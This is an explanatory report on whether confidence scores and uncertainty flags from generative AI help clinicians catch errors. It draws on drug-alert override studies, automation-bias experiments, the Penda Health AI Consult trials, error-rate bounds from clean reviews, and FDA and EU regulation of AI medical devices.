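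A less sensitive flag could work better. Suppose it marks 50% of the errors and only 5% of the correct answers. That produces about 73 flags, of which about a third mark real errors. If readers take these rarer flags more seriously, they might catch 80% of the flagged errors (20 of 25) and 5 of the 25 unflagged ones. The total of 25 is one more than before, with a third of the checking. To choose the best threshold, developers therefore need to know how people respond to the flag as well as how accurate it is.

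### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital software has warned prescribers about dangerous drug combinations for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on how clinicians respond to frequent warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts. Prescribers overrode 79.8% of the alerts, going ahead with the order anyway. The rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies.

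Prescribers may override most alerts, even those about the most dangerous drug combinations. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers two years at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, where the software raised 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. The most frequent alert was for patients prescribed two blood thinners at once, and prescribers overrode it 92.4% of the time.

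The usual explanation for overridden alerts is *alert fatigue*, in which people who receive many irrelevant alerts start ignoring the relevant ones too. But an override can also be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason to proceed.

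Prescribers can be right to override most alerts and still dismiss many that deserve action. In one study covered by the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, prescribers overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and assessors judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. At those rates, out of every 1,000 alerts, prescribers would accept 70 and override 930, about 104 of them wrongly.

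Alert fatigue is hard to separate from other reasons for dismissing a warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that each additional alert made an override more likely, which is consistent with fatigue. But the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, and a clinician who knows that a patient has tolerated a painkiller has a sensible reason to dismiss the same warning again. Timing can also lead clinicians to dismiss a warning. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing a prompt about resuscitation because it appeared when they had opened the patient's chart for "a very specific goal".

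*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital that made overrides harder by requiring physicians to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. Physicians still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, which is within the range reported by other hospitals that didn't require passwords. But every override now followed a conversation with a pharmacist about the danger, so physicians could no longer prescribe a forbidden combination just by clicking the wrong button.

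These alerts come from rules about drugs, while an uncertainty flag comes from a model's estimate of the uncertainty in its own answer. Clinicians might respond differently to the two, but they would have good reason to start ignoring a flag that is wrong 84% of the time, as in the worked example. In the research on drug alerts, only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes, and research on AI flags could easily have the same gap.

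### Advice that clinicians accept too readily

People can also trust a computer too much, accepting its recommendation and disregarding evidence against it. This tendency, called *automation bias*, may lead a reader to accept an answer despite the uncertainty flag next to it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made many more mistakes than a hospital would accept, so the figures may not carry over to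 practice.

Training in AI does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

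Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in half the cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other cases, the loss averaged about 28 points per flawed case. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how either kind of advice compares with none.

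Clinicians may not notice that wrong advice has influenced them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy.

Some clinicians show the opposite of automation bias and rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes dermatologists who, when they were wrong and the AI was right, switched to its answer in only 10% of cases. Users like these would need to be persuaded to consider the AI's advice, and displaying its uncertainty might make them even less willing to do so.

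Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested something closer to a confidence signal. Their system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites the documents it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

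The next table compares the two groups of dermatology participants. Ideal users would score 100% in both columns.

| | Own answer wrong, AI right: switched to AI's answer | Own answer right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Factors* | 10% | 86% |
| Chanda and colleagues, all cases | 64% | 65% |
| Chanda and colleagues, a citation seemed to support the AI | 77% | 35% |
| Chanda and colleagues, no citation seemed to support it | 34% | 92% |

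Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support in at least one citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when none did.

These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated the citations, so the apparent support may not have caused them to change their minds. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from any useful but imperfect signal of reliability. People learn to follow the signal because it is usually right, which makes them more likely to be misled when it is wrong. A high confidence score on a wrong answer could have the same effect.

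### Experiments that displayed uncertainty

Few experiments have shown medical professionals an uncertainty score and recorded what they did. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes one in which five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's classification and uncertainty score. Some of the wrong classifications had high uncertainty and others low. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong.

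The researchers reasonably conclude that scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But the study had no comparison group without scores, so the experts might have agreed with even more of the wrong classifications if they had seen no scores. The scores may also have caused some of the agreement, since low uncertainty on a wrong answer can lead a reader to accept it. The study also had only five participants, and classifying isolated images is very different from working in a clinic.

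A larger experiment did have a comparison group, but it tested users of language models in general, not clinicians at work. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links to check. One group saw only the answers. The others saw the model's uncertainty in one of three forms:

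- A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model.
- A diagram with a score for each reasoning step also lowered their confidence, and it led them to do less checking on the web.
- Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability, made people agree with the model more often.

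None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. The scores may also have been poor, because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence that current methods often produce. Better scores might have helped, but the results still count against the idea that more detail about uncertainty makes people more careful. People seem to have relied on the step-by-step diagram instead of checking.

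How clinicians would use prediction sets is even less clear. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set such as "pulmonary embolism or pneumonia" may be better than a single answer at conveying that the evidence fits several diagnoses. But it also notes that there is no clear account of how such sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. Even when a set contains the right diagnosis, a clinician can pick the wrong one.

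In *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) suggest showing cancer specialists a model's uncertainty as a traffic light instead of a number. They worry that a numerical threshold would become a "magic cutoff", like the fixed value that some doctors use to separate benign from malignant lesions on PET scans, even though readings vary between scanners and patients. A traffic light also depends on cutoffs, which they would set separately for each model and clinic. They present the design as an illustration and have not tested it with clinicians.

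To find out whether flags help, researchers could give clinicians the same AI answers, including some confident errors, and randomly assign who sees the flags. The important results would be how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. A survey of whether clinicians liked the display would not show whether the flags improved their decisions.

### Finding the right answer in time

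A reader who sees a "low confidence" flag knows that something may be wrong but not what to do instead. van Daalen and colleagues suggest treating a flagged answer like a difficult case, by asking a colleague, ordering a further test such as a biopsy, or waiting if the disease progresses slowly. In the methotrexate example, the doctor could call a pharmacist. But each of these takes effort, and when readers change an answer, the new one is not always right.

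Prescription checks give some idea of how often a warning fails to correct a problem. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers a hospital whose software warns physicians about faulty prescriptions. Physicians revised 50,418 of these prescriptions (about 41%) and left 73,496 unrevised. The hospital counted 69% of the revised prescriptions and 8% of the unrevised ones as successful interceptions. Physicians accepted 160 of 220 objections from pharmacists (73%). The pharmacists presumably objected to clearer or more serious problems, but a person can also explain an objection and propose an alternative.

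Timing becomes a greater problem when an AI system takes several actions in a row. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a confidence score on the final output comes too late, because an early mistake may have shaped everything after it. They propose asking at each step whether intervening would change the outcome. For instance, a system might misread a patient's allergy, choose an antibiotic and send the order to the pharmacy. A warning is most useful before the system sends the order, even if the system could estimate its error more accurately afterwards.

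### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check their notes, tests, diagnoses and treatment plans during the visit. It responds in one of three colours:

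- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

Each response also includes a reason and a suggested action. The clinician makes the final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic to one of the two groups. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

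The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the difference may reflect better documentation. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

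#### Which parts of the workflow mattered

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a field in the record. Penda had first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Slow responses in the first month also made the advice arrive too late, so the developers cut the average response time to below three seconds.

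Penda used examples in the prompt to adjust the threshold for red alerts. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert because the diagnosis depends on them. Gaps in the patient's history had triggered too many red alerts, so the developers made that rule more lenient.

Even with these changes, in the first month clinicians who could see the alerts left red alerts unresolved in almost as many visits as those who could not (between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups). Managers then coached clinicians, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards.

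Coaching probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the software changes, because Penda also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month and nobody randomly assigned clinicians to coaching. Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so clinicians were avoiding some mistakes before any warning appeared.

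One infant's death shows how a correct alert can fail. The infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen early in the first month. AI Consult raised several red alerts recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. The alerts did not always appear on the screen then, and the software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

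When the final check of the diagnosis was green, physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% when it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. The colours were informative, but a clinician who treated green as an all-clear would have missed many problems. Physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, so the exact rates are uncertain.

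#### A later trial with patient outcomes

Fewer errors in the record may not mean healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in a trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts.

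Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. So the trial did not establish a benefit, and its results make a large one unlikely.

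Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But most patients in primary care recover quickly whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in decisions may prevent few failures. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

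The trial also measured how clinicians responded to red alerts. Experts rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, which may be why clinicians often did not fully follow good advice.

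A warning can still help an individual patient get the right care. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day "that child would have just gone home".

#### A second reader, not a confidence score

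AI Consult reviewed decisions that clinicians had already made, and its colours showed how serious a possible mistake was, not how much the model doubted its own answers. This gave it two advantages over an uncertainty flag. The clinician and the model had each assessed the case, so one could catch what the other missed, and the alert explained the problem and suggested what to do about it. An uncertainty flag on an AI-written answer usually comes from the same model that made the mistake, and the reader still has to find the correct answer.

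The Penda results are therefore good evidence for well-timed second opinions but only indirect evidence for confidence scores. They suggest that a flag would work better if it appeared before the clinician committed to a plan and came with a reason and an action, and if managers tracked what happened next. Nobody has tested whether those features would make a model's uncertainty estimates for its own output as useful as second opinions.

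### How device makers rank risk controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation both set an order of priority for risk controls in which warnings come last. Manufacturers should first remove or reduce a risk through safe design. They should then add protective measures against the risks that remain, and finally give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

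Feeding tubes illustrate the order. Liquid food can kill a patient if a nurse connects the feeding tube to an intravenous line. A connector that does not fit the line prevents this by design. A pump that detects the wrong connection and stops is a protective measure. A "not for intravenous use" label is information, and it works only if the nurse reads it.

The same order applies to generative AI:

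| Priority | Type of control | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design | The system copies blood results into a letter but cannot recommend a dose | Whether the restriction covers the dangerous uses |
| 2 | Protective measure | The system withholds an answer when its estimated risk of error is too high | The risk estimate, and whoever answers instead |
| 3 | Information | The system shows the answer with "confidence 55%" | The estimate, and the reader's response |

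Some designs fall between information and a protective measure. The EU regulation counts alarms as protective measures, and Penda's red window could qualify as an alarm, but a clinician could acknowledge it and carry on. The daily password was a stronger barrier because the clinician had to talk to a pharmacist.

The earlier example of 1,000 answers shows why the order makes sense and where it can mislead. Without flags, readers miss 30 of the 50 errors. With flags, they miss 26 if they are attentive and 33 if they are tired. If the system instead withholds the 225 flagged answers and a reviewer answers those questions, reassured readers still miss 12 of the 15 remaining errors. A reviewer who is wrong 1% of the time adds about two errors, for a total of 14. But if the withheld questions are hard and the reviewer is wrong 6% of the time, the total rises to about 26, the same as with flags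 and attentive readers.

A restricted design does not need an uncertainty estimate. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors occur among 100 questions about children's doses, and the developer blocks the system from answering those questions. Without flags, readers miss 18 of the other 30 errors. If a pharmacist who is wrong 1% of the time answers the 100 questions, about one more error gets through, making 19 in total. The restriction also blocks confident errors about children's doses, which neither a flag nor an abstention rule would catch. However, clinicians also lose the system's 80 correct answers.

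The ranking is therefore a sensible order for considering controls, but it does not show how well a particular control works. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that each control is effective. Measuring the calibration of a displayed confidence score would test only the score, so the manufacturer would also have to test whether clinicians who see it catch more errors.

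## What uncertainty estimates contribute to a deployment decision

A confidence score describes how doubtful one answer is, but a hospital's decision to deploy a generative AI system affects thousands of future cases. For that decision, the hospital mainly needs to know how often the system will make a serious error and how sure it can be of that rate.

Suppose two systems each draft 10,000 discharge summaries a year. The first attaches a good confidence score to every draft, and 2% of its summaries still contain a serious error after doctors have used the scores and corrected the drafts. The second gives no scores, and 0.1% of its summaries contain a serious error after doctors have checked them. That is 200 summaries with serious errors a year against 10, so the hospital should choose the second system if the two are otherwise equal. The first system's scores may help doctors find errors,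 but the 2% rate already includes that benefit.

### What a clean review proves

Suppose clinicians review $n$ randomly chosen outputs and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the probability of such a clean review is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

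If a review of $n$ cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. With 300 error-free cases, the bound is about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but if it were above 1%, the review would probably have found an error. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 error-free cases, which would take 2,500 hours to review at five minutes each.

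If the reviewers do find errors, they need more cases to reach the same bound. The numbers here are rounded.

| Serious errors found | Cases for a bound of 1% | Cases for 1 in 1,000 | Cases for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

A good system can also fail a small review. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing a review of 300 cases that allows no such errors. Reviewing 770 cases and allowing up to three errors raises that chance to about 46%. A hospital should therefore set the number of cases and permitted errors before the review starts, and plan for more than the minimum number of cases.

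The acceptable upper bound on the rate of serious errors depends on how many people use the system and how much harm the errors cause. Clinicians sent 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, so if 1 in 10,000 answers were seriously wrong, there would be 27,000 seriously wrong answers.

### What the bound assumes

The reviewed cases have to be a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Cases selected by a vendor or taken from a hospital with different patients don't meet this condition. Even a random sample may include too few patients from a small group to give a tight bound on that group's error rate. If 15 of the 300 patients are children and the review finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for children is still 18%.

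The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 outputs come from 30 patients, with ten outputs each, and an error in a patient's record makes all ten wrong. The review then contains only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Another assumption is that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a fraction $s$ of them, the bound from $n$ clean cases becomes roughly $3/(sn)$. If reviewers catch 60% of serious errors, 300 clean cases give a bound of 1.7%, and the hospital needs 500 to bring it back to 1%. Because even medically trained reviewers often disagree, a hospital should define "serious" in advance and have two people mark some of the same cases.

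Using another language model as the reviewer can make it affordable to review 30,000 cases. But $s$ is then the share of serious errors that the reviewing model catches, and measuring it requires a good number of serious errors that people have found. A good system makes few such errors, so they are scarce. If the reviewing model has learned the same outdated guideline as the system, it will also pass the resulting wrong answers, however many cases it reviews.

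Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the developer corrects a fault that the review uncovered, the case that revealed it can't be counted as error-free, because the developer knew about that case when making the correction. The new version needs a fresh sample. A version with a new underlying model also needs one, unless there is other reason to believe its errors are no more frequent.

### Why the scores cannot replace the review

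Averaging the confidence scores gives a reliable estimate of the error rate only if the scores are calibrated. If they are, and they average 99.99%, about 1 answer in 10,000 is wrong. But someone would have to mark about 30,000 answers scored 99.99% to confirm that they are wrong no more often than that, so averaging the scores doesn't avoid the work of marking answers. The scores also usually estimate only whether an answer is right, without distinguishing a wrong date from a wrong dose.

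Withholding doubtful answers can lower the error rate among those released. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are seriously wrong, and the system withholds the 1,000 most doubtful, which include 60 of the 100. The rate of serious errors then falls from 1% to 0.44% (40 of the 9,000 released answers).

To verify the 0.44%, clinicians have to review answers that the system released, even though these look safe and reviewers naturally prefer to check the doubtful ones. Reviewing only the withheld answers gives no information about the 40 errors that reach patients.

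### The FDA's discussion paper

Regulators make a similar decision for a whole market. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI. The agency's introduction, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for evidence. The introduction also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

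The most detailed account of the contents is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review. The paper sketches a way of ranking risk along two axes. One is how independently a software function acts:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
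2. It gives information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling a patient how to adjust their insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

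Displaying a confidence score doesn't change a system's position on this grid. The position may depend on whether users can check the output, so the same function could rank higher when patients use it than when specialists do. Patients who can't check the advice can't check the score either, so adding one does little to close the gap between them and specialists.

The FDA also considers disclaimers such as "talk to your doctor". According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, such a phrase "may not" make advice less directive. Innolitics reports the same view without the "may". On either reading, the FDA's concern is what the output leads people to do. The same reasoning would seem to apply to "confidence 55%" beside an instruction to take more insulin.

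#### Testing calibration and deferral

The FDA is considering evaluating devices before they reach the market through a combination of benchmarks and what it calls clinical confirmation. The benchmarks would test the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it. Innolitics lists ten elements that developers would choose from according to the device's use and risk. One covers calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral, and under it false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.

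If a model always recommends an outdated treatment for gonorrhoea, its answers all agree, but a benchmark with an up-to-date answer key can reveal the error. This works only if the benchmark includes that question, so it can't replace a check on the open-ended questions that clinicians ask.

Other elements would limit how much a developer could gain by making a device more cautious, because refusing too many requests or sending too many people to emergency care would each count as a failure. A device that deferred every case would therefore do badly, even though it never gave a wrong answer.

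At a November 2024 meeting, before the discussion paper came out, members of an FDA advisory committee said they wanted submissions for generative devices to include uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

Clinical confirmation would range from running the device on past patients' data to a prospective study, which the FDA doesn't expect to need in every case. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the amount of evidence required for each part of the risk grid is still undecided. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA also asks how to choose sample sizes, whether to assess the clinician and the AI as a team, and whether to compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which might be a delayed specialist review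 or nothing.

Whether a system's error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often existing care goes wrong. A serious-error rate of 1% is a good reason to reject a system if clinicians working alone make such errors in 0.2% of cases, but the system could be an improvement if they make them in 3%.

### More doubt before launch, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's device centre "is considering whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitor their products more closely after launch. This uncertainty concerns the overall balance of benefit and risk, which is separate from the confidence score a device displays for a given answer. A device with excellent confidence scores could still have a very uncertain error rate.

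Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible parts of such monitoring:

- repeating the benchmarks at intervals
- having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A pre-launch study tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy also stresses that the exchange would save companies money, and its clients would benefit.

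Suppose a device launches after 300 cases without a serious error, but its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%. If 50,000 patients use it in the first month, about 250 of them will get a seriously wrong output. Clinicians who review a random 1,000 of that month's cases will find about five errors, and the chance that they find none is under 1%. Monitoring therefore finds the problem quickly, but a review of 1,000 comparable cases before launch would probably have found it without exposing any patients.

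For errors already present at launch, monitoring is a poor substitute for a larger review beforehand. Monitoring is necessary for errors that arise later, when a supplier replaces the model or a new group of patients starts using the device, because no study before launch could have sampled them. Waiting also harms future users if the device is good and they have no other care. That could justify an earlier launch, preferably to a small number of patients at first.

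The FDA might not adopt the exchange. Lenz (2026) says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing guidance allows data collected after launch to fill some gaps, but that the device centre has been reluctant to rely on it. A petition described by the American College of Radiology (ACR) proposes a similar exchange for software that detects or diagnoses disease on medical images. A company with one such product already cleared could launch a similar one without prior review, within limits, in return for monitoring.

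#### Responses to the consultation

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* puts the number of comments at more than 500, with widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It worries that small differences in how a company describes its product could otherwise lead to very different obligations. It agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive. The Chamber would also replace broad claims about a device's "competency" with tests of specific tasks, which should identify where the device is reliable and what uncertainties remain. Testing specific tasks makes statistical sense because a bound on an error rate applies only to the tasks from which the test cases came.

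Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In a statement, the American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk.

The providers' position is reasonable for a device's design and general testing. But a developer can't measure the error rate in a particular hospital without that hospital's records and some of its clinicians' time. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). MedTech Dive, a trade publication, quotes a government spokesperson as saying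 the FDA's paper is meant to inform future guidance. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

### A fixed algorithm for the insulin dose

UpDoc, a device that helps patients with diabetes adjust their insulin, takes a different approach to the risk of a wrong answer. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. According to Innolitics, a language model holds the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose, under a clinician's supervision.

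The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The clearance covers this narrow function. It is not evidence that the FDA has found a language model safe to prescribe insulin independently, and Innolitics warns against reading it that way.

Suppose such a design raises the dose by two units when a patient's fasting glucose is above 130 mg/dL, and lowers it by four units and alerts a clinician when it is below 70. Engineers can test this rule on every possible reading. They therefore don't need 30,000 error-free cases to establish that it will never recommend 20 extra units for a reading of 150, whatever the patient says and however the language model phrases the reply.

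A confidence score on a dose written by a language model might flag "20 extra units" as doubtful, but it would miss the error if the model wrote the same wrong dose every time. Even a perfectly calibrated score would not limit how large a mistake could be.

The fixed rule doesn't protect against wrong inputs. If the patient says "68" and the language model records "168", the rule adds two units instead of subtracting four, and the patient's blood sugar could fall dangerously low. The same would happen if the patient mentioned feeling shaky and the model didn't pass this on. The error is limited to six units on that day, but repeated errors could add up.

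The conversation still needs a measured error rate. This is much easier to measure than the error rate of free-form medical advice, because a reviewer only has to compare the number the patient gave with the number the algorithm received. An uncertainty estimate could also help by flagging when a number might be either 68 or 168, so that the model can ask the patient to repeat it. Reading every number back would be safer still.

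This design works because doctors already adjust insulin by explicit rules. They have no comparable rules for listing the possible causes of an unusual illness. For such tasks, a developer can restrict what the system does but can't replace the language model's judgement with a short calculation.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the FDA's more formal document on AI devices is its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers how to manage risk over a product's whole life and what documents companies should submit. It also recommends ways to make devices transparent to their users, including through the user interface, as ACR notes. The draft was issued for comment, and its recommendations wouldn't bind companies even in final form. The law does require a company to satisfy the FDA that its device is safe and effective, by whichever route applies.

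FUTURE-AI, an international guideline published in 2025 by 117 experts from 50 countries, is more explicit about uncertainty. It recommends that developers provide calibrated uncertainty estimates as part of quality control, so that users know how much confidence to place in a result. The guideline is a consensus among researchers and has no legal force. A hospital could make the recommendation binding by writing it into a purchasing contract, which should also state on whose patients the developer has to demonstrate the calibration.

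The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes an AI-based medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it. The developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions both that level and the metrics used to measure it. The developer must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to competent people and monitor the system in use.

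The Act doesn't require a specific level of accuracy or a confidence score for each answer. A developer who provides such scores must still declare how accurate the system is overall. The scores might help the developer meet the duty to enable oversight, by helping people interpret the output.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment to the EU's AI law postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. In the meantime, the EU's existing regulation on medical devices continues to apply.

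### A silent trial in one hospital

Regulatory approval doesn't establish a system's error rate in a particular hospital, where the patients, records and software settings may differ from those in the developer's tests. ACR has stressed local acceptance testing in its comments to the FDA on AI devices. A hospital can run such a test as a *silent trial*, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. The system runs on live cases, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output.

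Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions a week for six weeks. Clinicians then mark a random 1,000 of the 6,000 answers, and the hospital splits the marked answers in half.

The hospital uses the first half of the answers to recalibrate the scores. If 300 answers have scores averaging 95%, and 246 of them are right, the hospital replaces the 95% with 82%. With 300 answers, the 82% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The hospital also uses this half to choose the score below which the system will withhold an answer.

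The hospital uses the second half to test the threshold. If the threshold releases 450 of the 500 answers, and none of the 450 contains a serious error, the rate of serious errors among released answers is below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. The hospital can't use the first half for this test, because it chose the threshold to suit those cases.

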